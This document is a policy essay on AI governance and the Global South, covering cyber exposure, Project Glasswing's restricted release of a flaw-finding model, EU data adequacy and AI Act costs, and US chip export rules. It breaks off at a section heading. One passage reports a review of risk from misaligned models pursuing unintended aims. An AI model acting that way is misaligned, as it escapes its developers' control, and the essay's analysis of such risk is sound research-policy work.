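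Poverty gives a country that protection only until its services go online, which tends to happen before it has the specialists to defend them. Kenya, where a phone often doubles as a bank account, is well into this stage. Fraudsters there obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards in 2025 and drained about $3.8 million from mobile wallets. The countries most exposed to cyberattack today are therefore probably those in the middle, with essential services online but too few people to guard them. Cybercrime is also a problem in Asia and the South Pacific, where more than half of the countries INTERPOL surveyed reported that it makes up 30% of all recorded crime.

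### Disease

The outcome of a disease depends heavily on hospital care, whereas a computer virus does similar things to similar machines everywhere. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed about 11,300 of some 28,600 known patients (40%), almost all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Hospitals in the United States and Europe treated 27 patients, of whom five (19%) died. That group was small, and many in it were health workers who got care early, but intensive nursing almost certainly saved some of the 27.

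Covid-19, like cyberattacks, caused its heaviest known losses in middle-income countries rather than the poorest ones. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths in its first two years. Low-income countries, with about 9% of the world's people, had 4% of those deaths. Lower-middle-income countries, which include India, had a little over 40% of the people and 53% of the deaths. Poor countries have young populations, and Covid mostly killed the old. Many also keep incomplete death records, so the estimate for them is rough.

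This offers the poorest countries little reassurance, for two reasons. An engineered pathogen might not spare the young. Rich countries also bought most of the early supply of Covid vaccines, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In a worse pandemic, a country without enough hospital beds or early access to vaccines would have very few other ways to limit deaths.

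How likely AI is to cause such a pandemic is a separate question. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 treats the production of chemical and biological weapons as one of three routes to catastrophe, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An essay on open-access AI published by Brookings, an American think tank, describes Africa as ill-equipped to enforce safeguards against such dangers. If the danger is real, African governments have good reason to want someone else to control it at its source.

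### What poorer states can do about developers

The third step is close to true for Malawi and only partly true for India. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), all members of the African research programme ILINA, object that researchers on catastrophic risk focus almost entirely on the United States, China and Europe. They describe four ways countries of the Global South could affect whether anyone builds a dangerous system.

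First, a poorer state can be exposed as a place where models are trained. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by 2023, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there. A government that hosts such sites can regulate what happens in them, but only a few developing countries are in that position.

Labour is another source of leverage. Companies have paid workers in poorer countries to label data and rate a model's answers, and have used those ratings to train the model. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments could raise the minimum wage for this work, or tax it more, to make highly capable AI more expensive to build. They concede that the leading companies might just pay the extra cost. Companies have since relied more on automatic checks and on feedback from other models, so this leverage is probably weaker than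 it was.

Governments could also regulate people who adapt open-weight models. Abungu and colleagues would require anyone adapting the most advanced models to assess and report the risks, with lighter demands on small developers. If the assessment found severe risk, they would require official approval for the release. They accept that this would work only with capable agencies, and name India and Singapore as countries that could do it.

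Their fourth lever, treaty-making, is the one most available to small states. Developing countries have used it with little market power, relying on their numbers and a good case. In the 2015 Paris climate talks, India led them in insisting that rich countries take on stricter duties, and under the agreement rich countries should take the lead. At the WTO, the African Group and its allies pressed for a special discussion of patents and public health, which led to a 2001 declaration confirming that governments could license cheaper copies of patented medicines.

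In both negotiations, however, developing countries were asking for lighter duties or wider access. Abungu and colleagues worry that the same could happen with AI. If governments come to believe that highly capable AI is essential for their development, they may use their influence to weaken safety rules. The researchers propose bringing these governments into the talks early, since countries that have to fight for a voice will distrust the outcome. A club that presented them with finished standards would risk creating that distrust.

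Taxing data labelling would eliminate jobs in a poor country, so they propose that aid and loan conditions could encourage governments to do it. Rich lenders would still be using money to change poor countries' tax laws, even though African researchers proposed the conditions.

Abungu and colleagues open their paper by quoting Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's claim that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". If that is right, every state, however poor, needs strict rules. The claim is mostly wrong for training frontier models, because most countries have hardly any advanced chips. It is more plausible for adapting open-weight models, which takes far less equipment. But a determined group could do that in almost any country, and 190 separate regulators would struggle to catch it, so the decision that matters most is the developer's choice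 to release the model.

Poorer states also find it hard to check developers' claims, partly because of the lack of access that Thigo complained about in New Delhi. According to the Brookings essay, Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, said his requests to examine models met with scepticism. Even when a model is free to download, the equipment to examine it is scarce. In a survey of African data scientists, 1% had their own graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and another 4% paid to rent them. The rest used ordinary laptops or free cloud services with usage limits.

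### Project Glasswing

If the fourth step is right, poorer states should gain when a developer holds back a dangerous model. Anthropic did this in 2026, and the results were mixed.

In April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised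 up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

The restriction probably helped poorer countries at first. A bank in Kampala runs much the same operating systems and browsers as a bank in New York, so when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, both can install the fix. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, defenders in Uganda would have had it, but so would criminals, and a country with few defenders would have fared badly against them.

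But shared software is only part of what a country runs, and Apple will not check the code of a national identity system or a local mobile-money service. Repairs also help only those who install them. INTERPOL blames unpatched flaws for a breach at Namibia's national telecoms company that exposed nearly 500,000 records. A published repair can leave organisations that are slow to install it worse off, because attackers can use it to find the flaw.

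On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with the fewest partners, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. Uganda has about 50 million people, so even an attack on its entire grid could not directly affect 100 million.

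Indian organisations gained access with this second group. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that there were fewer than ten, from both government and business, and that they remained unnamed. In the preceding weeks, the IT ministry and Nasscom, the software industry's association, had held meetings to seek access. India could push for access because Anthropic wants its industry as a customer.

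The Financial Times named 14 countries in the expansion. According to IDM, an Australian trade publication, they were Australia, New Zealand, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland and India. None is African or low-income, and India is the only developing country. Anthropic declined to publish its own list, so organisations in other countries may have been admitted. *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (Business Today, 2026) reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the newcomers. AFRIPOL, the African Union's body for police cooperation, would have been a natural counterpart, and adding it would hardly have strained a project of about 200 members.

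Anthropic presented the work as a priority for democratic states and as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Zambia's government could fairly conclude that its own safety was not the main purpose. The company also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools, that it intended to reach many more countries, and that rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. An African grid operator that got access late would therefore lose some or all of the defenders' temporary head start.

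Access has since become much wider. In August Anthropic opened the cyber abilities of a newer model to more defenders and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since 6 October, organisations and individuals with a paid account have been able to apply for the lowest of three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Applicants must prove their identity and describe their security work, and organisations must also confirm certain safeguards. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The published requirements do not mention the safety laws of an applicant's country, so Malawi's computer emergency team could qualify without Malawi joining any agreement.

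Poorer states still lack money and staff, and their access depends on the discretion of Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic says the slow part of the work is now checking and repairing flaws, which takes people that Malawi doesn't have. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that the company has committed up to $15 million to help American state, local, tribal and territorial governments defend themselves. Poor national governments would benefit from similar help. The highest level of access involves a review in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic can also withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Washington can intervene more abruptly, as it did in June, when Anthropic suspended two newer models after an order against their use by foreigners. Lovett would give the company some credit for publishing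 its rules, but Pettit would object that it is still the judge in its own case.

Project Glasswing was a company's decision about its own product, and no state had to pass a law to benefit. But an AI safety club that withheld models from uncertified states would face the same problem on a larger scale. Its members would have the best tools for finding flaws, while outsiders, who on average have weaker defences, would have to wait for them. A club could avoid most of this harm by exempting defensive work from its restrictions and letting hospitals, grid operators and emergency teams apply directly for access, whatever their government had signed.

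### What the argument can justify

The case for binding developers is strong because they make the decisions that create the danger and are few enough to inspect. It is much harder to extend that case to duties on a state with no developers, since the earlier calculation showed that such a state adds little to anyone's safety by joining a club.

What a state hosts is a better guide to its obligations. India has large data centres, so it could reasonably be required to know who trains what in them. A country with scam centres should help foreign police close them. A country with neither would only have to promise, as suggested earlier, not to host unlicensed training.

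Wiaterek and colleagues give a reason for poorer states to do more than this. They argue that safety and security make innovation last, because people adopt technology they trust and investors prefer predictable rules. Their best example is M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money service, which spread partly because users believed their money was secure. They also cite the Philippines' Bataan nuclear plant, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, as a case of planners ignoring local risks. The argument is persuasive, though both examples concern technology that a country meant to use at home. They support testing medical chatbots in local languages and defending ministries against ransomware, but they don't show that Kenya would gain by licensing training runs in Texas.

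The size of the danger is also in dispute. In its August report, Anthropic said there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October 2026 and tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

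Critics and defenders can both cite this finding. If the risk is low for now, the founders of a club have time to consult the states they mean to bind and cannot claim an emergency. But limited capability is a poor long-term safeguard when capabilities are growing this fast, so the time is worth using. METR reviewed only the danger from misaligned models, so its conclusion does not cover people who deliberately use AI to make a weapon or attack a power grid. The evidence on poorer countries' exposure is clearest for those deliberate uses.

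Under common but differentiated responsibilities, the climate principle that civil society groups put to the UN Dialogue, frontier developers and their governments would pay most of the cost of safety. Most people likewise think a factory should pay to filter its own smoke, even though the families downwind benefit too. Developers would pass some of the cost on to customers, including those in Dhaka and Nairobi, but a slightly higher price for using a model is a much lighter burden than funding a new government agency. If the club needs a poor state to do something for the benefit of others, such as monitoring a foreign company's data centre, the club should pay for it.

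Even rules that bind only developers could hurt poorer countries. The simplest way to stop people misusing a powerful open-weight model is never to release its weights, but that would harm laboratories in poorer countries that build on such models. The Brookings essay doubts that open access gives these countries much security anyway, since a company that shares its models today can stop tomorrow. It suggests that African governments negotiate for access to models in their agreements with the leading AI countries. A treaty that restricted open release could also guarantee access, by giving researchers in the affected countries supervised use of the restricted models.

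## European data and AI rules as a condition of market entry

The EU has been certifying other countries' data protection laws since 2000, so there is a record of which countries get approval, how long they wait and what they gain. No AI safety club certifies countries yet. The EU's AI Act instead puts duties on individual companies, wherever they are based.

### How European data law applies abroad

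The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Companies anywhere in the world must follow it if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or track people's behaviour there. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The GDPR also limits when an organisation in Europe may send personal data to another country.

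Suppose a Spanish airline wants a call centre in Nairobi to handle its bookings. The EU has not approved Kenya's data protection law, so the airline cannot send its passengers' details to Nairobi as freely as to Lisbon. The two companies could instead sign standard clauses written by the European Commission. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) reports that these clauses are expensive to use, especially for small companies, because companies may have to hire specialists and outside auditors and must draft new clauses whenever they change how they process the data.

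The EU calls such an approval an adequacy decision. The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Besides the text of its privacy law, the Commission considers the rule of law, the government's own access to personal data, and whether an independent regulator works in practice.

ITIF says that the adequacy decision rests exclusively with the Commission, but the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* describes a slightly wider procedure. The Commission makes a proposal, a board of European data regulators gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts it. Kenya can negotiate and supply evidence, but it has no vote, and the procedure includes no appeal to a body outside the EU.

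The Commission also chooses which countries to talk to, and its published criteria include the overall political relationship. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 21 August 2012* (2012), which approved Uruguay, the European Commission promised not to discriminate arbitrarily between countries in like conditions. Its treatment of the United States makes that promise hard to believe. The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, yet the Commission has approved three special arrangements under which American companies certify their own compliance, while many countries that modelled their laws on the GDPR have no such approval.

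American power has not protected those arrangements from the EU's highest court, which struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020 because they gave Europeans too little protection from American surveillance. Lovett would count a court that can overrule the Commission as a real constraint on arbitrary power. But the court protects Europeans, and it does little for a country still waiting for the Commission to consider it.

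### ITIF's figures

ITIF counted 16 adequacy decisions in July 2025, only two of them for countries it regards as part of the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay. It cited a study that found up to 14% more digital trade after approval, and complained that India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had adopted GDPR-style rules without getting approval in return. ITIF has disclosed funding from large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have to follow the European rules it criticises. This funding is a good reason to trace ITIF's figures to their sources, though it doesn't make them wrong.

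The count was accurate but went out of date in the month ITIF published its report. IAPP's *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* explains that one of the 16 decisions was for the European Patent Office, which is not a country. The Commission approved Brazil on 26 January 2026, and Brazil approved the EU the next day (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). Brazil brings the number of approved countries and territories to 16, three of them in Latin America.

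On 16 November 2026, Kenya finished negotiating a mutual adequacy arrangement with the EU, which would be the first of its kind with an African country. Each side must still adopt its own decision, and neither has announced a date (Musoba, 2026, *Kenya Nears EU Data Agreement for Outsourcing Ambitions*). Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, had hoped for a decision by mid-2025 (Privacy Laws & Business, *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*). Even if the decision comes early in 2027, Kenyan companies will have waited more than seven years since parliament passed the country's data protection law.

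India and South Africa still lack EU approval, but they are weak examples of countries that copied the GDPR without benefit. India's 2023 law lets the government exempt its own agencies, which is what European judges objected to in the American case. South Africa passed its law in 2013, three years before the EU adopted the GDPR, although it drew on an older European directive.

The 14% comes from *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses a standard trade model to estimate how much two countries would normally sell each other, given such things as distance, shared language and trade agreements, and then checks whether digital trade rose after an approval. It rose by 6% to 14%, depending on the partner and on how digital trade was defined. Most of the effect came from the arrangements with the United States. ITIF's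 *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023) noted this, but ITIF's 2026 report gives the 14% without the qualification.

The published version, *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower figure, estimating that approval raises digital trade with the EU by 7–9% compared with other trade. Approved countries also trade more with one another, but only when the United States is among them. The 7–9% figure depends on the method. In the 2025 manuscript of the same study, Ferracane and colleagues found no significant effect on total digital trade for any country except the United States. They found a gain for other countries only when they compared digital industries with the rest of the trade between the same two countries.

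The evidence for developing countries is more encouraging. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026), in *International Regulatory Cooperation and Services Trade*, found that approval increased exports of digitally deliverable services to other approved countries by about 28% for Argentina and 11% for Uruguay, though the full effect could take five years or more. If Kenyan companies sold €50 million of such services a year to approved countries, they would gain about €5.5 million a year at Uruguay's rate and €14 million at Argentina's. Two countries are a small sample, and Kenya may do better or worse than either.

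ITIF is therefore right that countries without approval probably lose trade, even though it chose the highest available number. But the same evidence gives Kenya its own reason to want approval, so its efforts are harder to see as mere submission.

### Why Kenya and others copied the law

ITIF attributes the spread of GDPR-style laws largely to economic pressure. Kenya shows how hard it is to separate that from other causes.

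Market access mattered. When Kenya's president signed the Data Protection Act in November 2019, officials presented it as a way to attract technology companies that had worried about the lack of safeguards. In the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Kenya Set to Gain Economically from EU Adequacy Decision* (2024), Kassait predicted "immense economic benefits" from European approval. The main hope is for more outsourcing work, and Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) also lists financial services, research and digital technology as industries that could benefit.

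European aid pushed in the same direction. The EU supported the bill, and Germany and the EU paid for *Data Without Borders* (2026), a report by Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner on how data flows could help the economy. *Kenya and the EU Align on Data Governance and AI* (2026), from the Kenyan site TechTrends, reports that the EU's ambassador in Nairobi, Henriette Geiger, spoke openly about Europe's part in shaping Kenya's data protection rules and AI strategy. TechTrends objected that "regulatory design is not neutral", because rules carry assumptions about risk and privacy that may not suit the country that adopts them.

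But Kenyans also wanted a privacy law for their own reasons. The 2010 constitution guarantees privacy, and draft data protection bills had circulated since 2012, well before the EU adopted the GDPR. In early 2019 the government began collecting biometric data from millions of people for a national identity system. Civil rights groups went to court to stop it, partly because no law protected the data, and the case was still pending when parliament passed the Act. India's law likewise followed a 2017 Supreme Court ruling that privacy is a fundamental right.

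Kenya probably chose the European model because it was convenient. In 2019 the GDPR was the most detailed law available, and European customers already knew it. ITIF thinks Kenya should have used the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data instead, but that convention did not take effect until 2023 because too few African states had ratified it.

Kenya's data protection Act allows a minister to order that certain kinds of data processing take place only on servers in Kenya. ITIF counts such requirements among the costs of following Europe, but the GDPR contains no general duty to keep data in the EU, so at least part of that cost comes from Kenya's own choice.

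Most likely, domestic demand led Kenya to pass a privacy law and European influence determined much of its content. Market pressure alone would not easily explain the laws in the rest of Africa. None of the 36 African countries with data protection laws has EU approval so far, so it is unlikely that all 36 governments passed them mainly to get it.

### What the laws cost and whom they protect

ITIF has some good evidence that privacy rules are expensive for companies. One study it cites found that the GDPR cut profits by about 8%. In Brazil, 17 Western companies selling privacy technology had entered the market by 2021, compared with four domestic ones. Copying a foreign law can evidently increase dependence on foreign technology, because foreign suppliers already have products that comply with the law.

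Other numbers in the report are much less persuasive. ITIF says restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. Most of South Africa's law took effect only in 2020, and Indonesia passed its own in 2022, so neither law can have caused those losses. ITIF also describes Kenya's start-up boom before 2019 but gives no comparable figures for later years, so a reader can't tell whether Kenya's law did any damage.

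Kenyans have also benefited from data protection rules. In September 2023 Kenya's regulator fined a digital lender nearly 3 million shillings, about $20,000, for using contact details it had obtained from third parties to send threatening messages. It fined a school for publishing pictures of pupils without their parents' consent. In May 2025 the Kenyan High Court ordered Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country.

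In July 2024, Brazil's data authority used the country's data protection law to order Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It let Meta resume only after the company agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. People in Nairobi and São Paulo experienced these harms, so the laws fit local risks well.

Protection is uneven because many regulators are short of money. Kenya's regulator said it lacked 76% of the resources it needed for its 2022 to 2025 plan. Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and issued no fines. ITIF concludes that such regulators mostly add paperwork to transfers that would have happened anyway. That may well be true in Cape Verde, and certifying countries only on the text of their laws would encourage it. The EU also considers whether the regulator is effective, which gives governments some reason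 to fund it.

### What the AI Act requires, and from whom

The AI Act of 2024 also applies to foreign companies if they sell an AI system or model in the EU, or if people there use what the system produces. Unlike the GDPR, it has no procedure for approving another country's laws, so good laws in Kenya would not excuse a Kenyan company from any of its duties under the Act.

ITIF treats AI laws in developing countries as further evidence of European influence, and points to Peru, which passed one in July 2023. The EU had published a draft of its AI Act by then, and Peru may have borrowed from it. But the Act did not take effect until August 2024, so Peruvian companies were not yet at risk of losing European customers over it.

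The Act requires companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Some of the Indian start-ups with government support could be covered if they sold their models in Europe, though the Act exempts many open-weight models from some of the paperwork.

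The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no such risk. It must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice that helps companies comply lists four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

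This part of EU law is the closest to the conditions proposed for a safety club, and it places almost no burden on developing countries. India's planned cluster of 3,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months at the speed used in the earlier examples, but few other developing countries could come close. Adapting someone else's model usually doesn't bring a company under these rules either, because the Commission treats the company as a new maker only if it uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. Adapting the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took less than a thousandth of 10^25 FLOP.

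The duties that do affect companies in Nairobi or Bangalore are those on "high-risk" applications, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or scores borrowers. These duties address familiar harms rather than catastrophe, so the best justification for them is the usual one for product standards, which is that a bank's customers in Lisbon deserve the same protection wherever the bank buys its software.

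In 2026 the EU amended the timetable, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Makers of models sold before August 2025 must also comply |
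| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk applications such as credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts (originally August 2027) |

The delay gives foreign companies 16 more months to prepare for the rules on credit scoring. It also shows that European companies have more influence over the timetable. They had lobbied their own governments for more time, while a Kenyan company got the same extension without anyone having to consult it.

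### A Nairobi company with a customer in Lisbon

Suppose a Nairobi company wants to sell a bank in Portugal software that scores loan applicants. The EU AI Act lists scoring individual borrowers as high-risk, so from December 2027 the company will have to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems before the sale.

The company must identify and reduce the risks to applicants. Its data must suit the people the system will score, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. A system trained on Kenyan mobile-money records will not assess Portuguese borrowers well, so the company will probably need Portuguese data. It must also make the system accurate and secure, keep automatic logs, write technical documentation, and design the software so that a bank employee can understand and override a score.

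The company can assess the product's compliance itself, without an outside inspector's approval. It must then sign a declaration, add the CE mark that European product law requires, and register the system in an EU database. Because it has no office in the EU, it must also appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities. After the sale, it must monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its documents for ten years. The bank's duties include assessing the software's effect on people's rights before using it and explaining the system's role to rejected applicants.

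In 2021 the Commission estimated that these requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system priced at €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. A company could absorb this, but the estimate leaves out the quality management system that the Act requires, which is the largest cost for a newcomer. The system consists of written procedures for everything from design to complaints. A study for the Commission estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

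For a company with a single Portuguese customer, the set-up alone would cost more than the sale brings in. For a company with 20 such customers paying €170,000 each, the set-up would cost 6% to 10% of first-year revenue. Lower Kenyan salaries would reduce the bill somewhat, and the Act lets very small companies use a simpler system. Still, the rules favour companies that already have many European customers, and most of those companies are in Europe or the United States.

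A competitor in Lisbon would have nearly the same duties, so the Act mostly passes the test of binding domestic and foreign companies equally. But it doesn't help them equally. European governments must set up "sandboxes", where companies can try out a system under a regulator's guidance, and small companies get priority only if they have a registered office or branch in the EU, which the Nairobi company does not. The penalties do take size into account. A small company that breaks these rules faces a maximum fine of 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

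The EU does offer Kenya other support. On 23 and 24 November 2026 the two sides launched a plan that includes internet connections for 3,000 schools, health centres and digital hubs, and AI partnerships for farming and work on different languages. Williams (2026), in *EU and Kenya launch digital roadmap and move towards data adequacy*, notes that the EU and Kenya did not specify who would fund particular works or when. None of the announced projects would help a small exporter prepare its documents for the AI Act. A shared office in Nairobi that did this for many companies would cost the EU very little and remove much of the disadvantage.

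The data agreement should let the bank send applicants' details to Nairobi without the standard clauses, but it would not remove the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision when the lender relies on it heavily.

If the company decides that complying is too expensive, it can keep selling to lenders in Kenya, Uganda or India, and the Act will not apply. Refusing does it fairly little harm, because it loses a chance to grow but keeps its software and existing customers.

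### What states that only use AI can do

The EU itself mostly uses models that others have built. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, distinguish developer states, chiefly the United States and China, from deployer states, whose businesses adapt existing models for particular jobs. They argue that even small deployer states can set and enforce rules for those businesses without foreign help.

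They reason that building a frontier model takes enormous resources, but adapting one is much like writing ordinary software. Many local companies can do it, so a regulator does not face a few large companies with a common interest in weak enforcement. These local companies have offices and assets within reach of its courts, and those that follow the rules have a reason to report rivals that don't. Hacker and colleagues advise governments to begin by updating their existing laws on data, health or finance, to train regulators and judges, and to provide public tools for testing AI.

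Kenya's action against the digital lender fits this account well. The regulator could fine the company that used the software without knowing who had written it or where. A Kenyan rule that every lender must explain a refusal could work the same way, whatever model the lender had bought. This weakens the claim that poorer countries must either copy EU rules or have none.

But the argument depends on a competitive market, and in Kenya one company, Safaricom, handles most mobile money. A regulator with a quarter of the resources it needs may find Safaricom almost as difficult to supervise as a large foreign company. Hacker and colleagues do say that deployer states should above all prevent such concentration, which is sound advice, but Kenya's mobile money market is already concentrated.

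They are also less optimistic about controlling model makers. Few countries can enforce their rules against companies abroad, so they recommend that deployer states form coalitions in the bodies that write technical standards, where each country usually has one vote. They see the AI Act as an example of deployer states acting together. A company that follows the right standards can presume it complies with the Act, so whoever writes the standards decides much of what compliance means.

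This route is of limited use to African states. Kenya, for example, can vote in the International Organization for Standardization, but the presumption of conformity comes from European standards, and the European bodies that adopt them, CEN and CENELEC, give votes only to their own members. The EU could answer the complaint that outsiders have no voice by giving countries whose companies must meet the standards a seat on the committees that draft them.

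A coalition could also pool its members' purchases, as in the earlier example of medical chatbots. Even a small country acting alone can decide how its banks and clinics may use a foreign model, but only while the company that makes the model and that company's government continue to supply it.

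## American limits on foreign access to AI chips and models

The American government has moved to limit foreign access to AI chips or models three times since January 2025. It first issued a worldwide rule on AI chips, which it dropped four months later. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to two new models, and both went offline worldwide for almost three weeks. In November 2026 it restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and began to require licences for exports to five more countries. These measures are the closest any government has come to setting conditions on frontier AI exports, but they differ from the clubs that researchers propose because no state could have got better terms by passing a good AI safety law.

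### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Until then, exporters of top-end AI chips had needed a licence mainly for China and several other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The rule (BIS, 2025) extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers with very different terms for granting licences. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counts about 150 countries in the middle tier.

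| Tier | Countries | Sales of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Local companies could buy freely after a one-time certification |
| Middle | About 150, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Poland and Switzerland | BIS would normally approve sales up to a national cap, then refuse them |
| Embargoed | China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes, including Sudan and Libya | BIS would normally refuse |

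The tiers depended on each country's relationship with the United States, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a think-tank paper on how companies could comply. All 18 favoured partners were rich, but many rich countries were left out.

BIS set the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so each country could import about 50,000 of them between 2025 and 2027. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have its cap doubled. Otherwise the cap was the same for every middle-tier country, so it allowed one H100 for every 28,000 people in India and one for every 27 in Estonia.

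Small orders fell outside the cap, so any customer in the top two tiers could buy the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Chips for data-centre companies that BIS had approved in advance did not count either, but these companies had their own limits. An American cloud company could get one approval for nearly the whole world, but had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. A company from the middle tier needed separate approval for each country, with a ceiling that rose to about 320,000 H100s by 2027, and its government had to have an arrangement with Washington. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its approval.

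The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, described American officials who worried about the spread of powerful AI systems and wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control over the most capable ones. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, also spoke of preserving America's leadership in AI, as Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission* reports. Other countries cannot easily tell the safety aim from the leadership aim, because both lead to fewer chips for them. A government worried mainly about dangerous models would restrain its own laboratories too, but the Diffusion Rule let American companies train models of any size in the United States without a licence.

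### Conditions for approved data centres

An approved company had to protect its data centres to the standard that American agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. An outside assessor with American accreditation had to certify compliance every year. The server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol day and night, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. The company also needed plans to stop anyone from seizing the chips or tampering with them, and twice a year it had to report how many chips it had and where they were. A company with a national approval also had to hand over a list of its customers.

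Most of these requirements make sense if the danger is theft. A frontier model stolen from a badly guarded building in Jakarta would be the same as one stolen in Texas. Trager and colleagues want similar precautions for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips, and a safety club could reasonably adopt much of the list. BIS also required companies to keep the chips from being used to support censorship or unlawful surveillance, a condition some citizens of middle-tier countries might have welcomed.

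Other conditions had more to do with rivalry. An approved company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese firms. It could not train the most capable closed models in a middle-tier country without permission from BIS, however secure the site was. It could adapt such a model there, but only with up to a quarter of the computing used to train the original. BIS would also normally refuse to let a company based outside the favoured countries obtain the weights (trained parameters) of such a model. An Indian company could therefore have met every security requirement and still not been allowed to do what a less careful American company could do at home.

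### Objections from India and Africa

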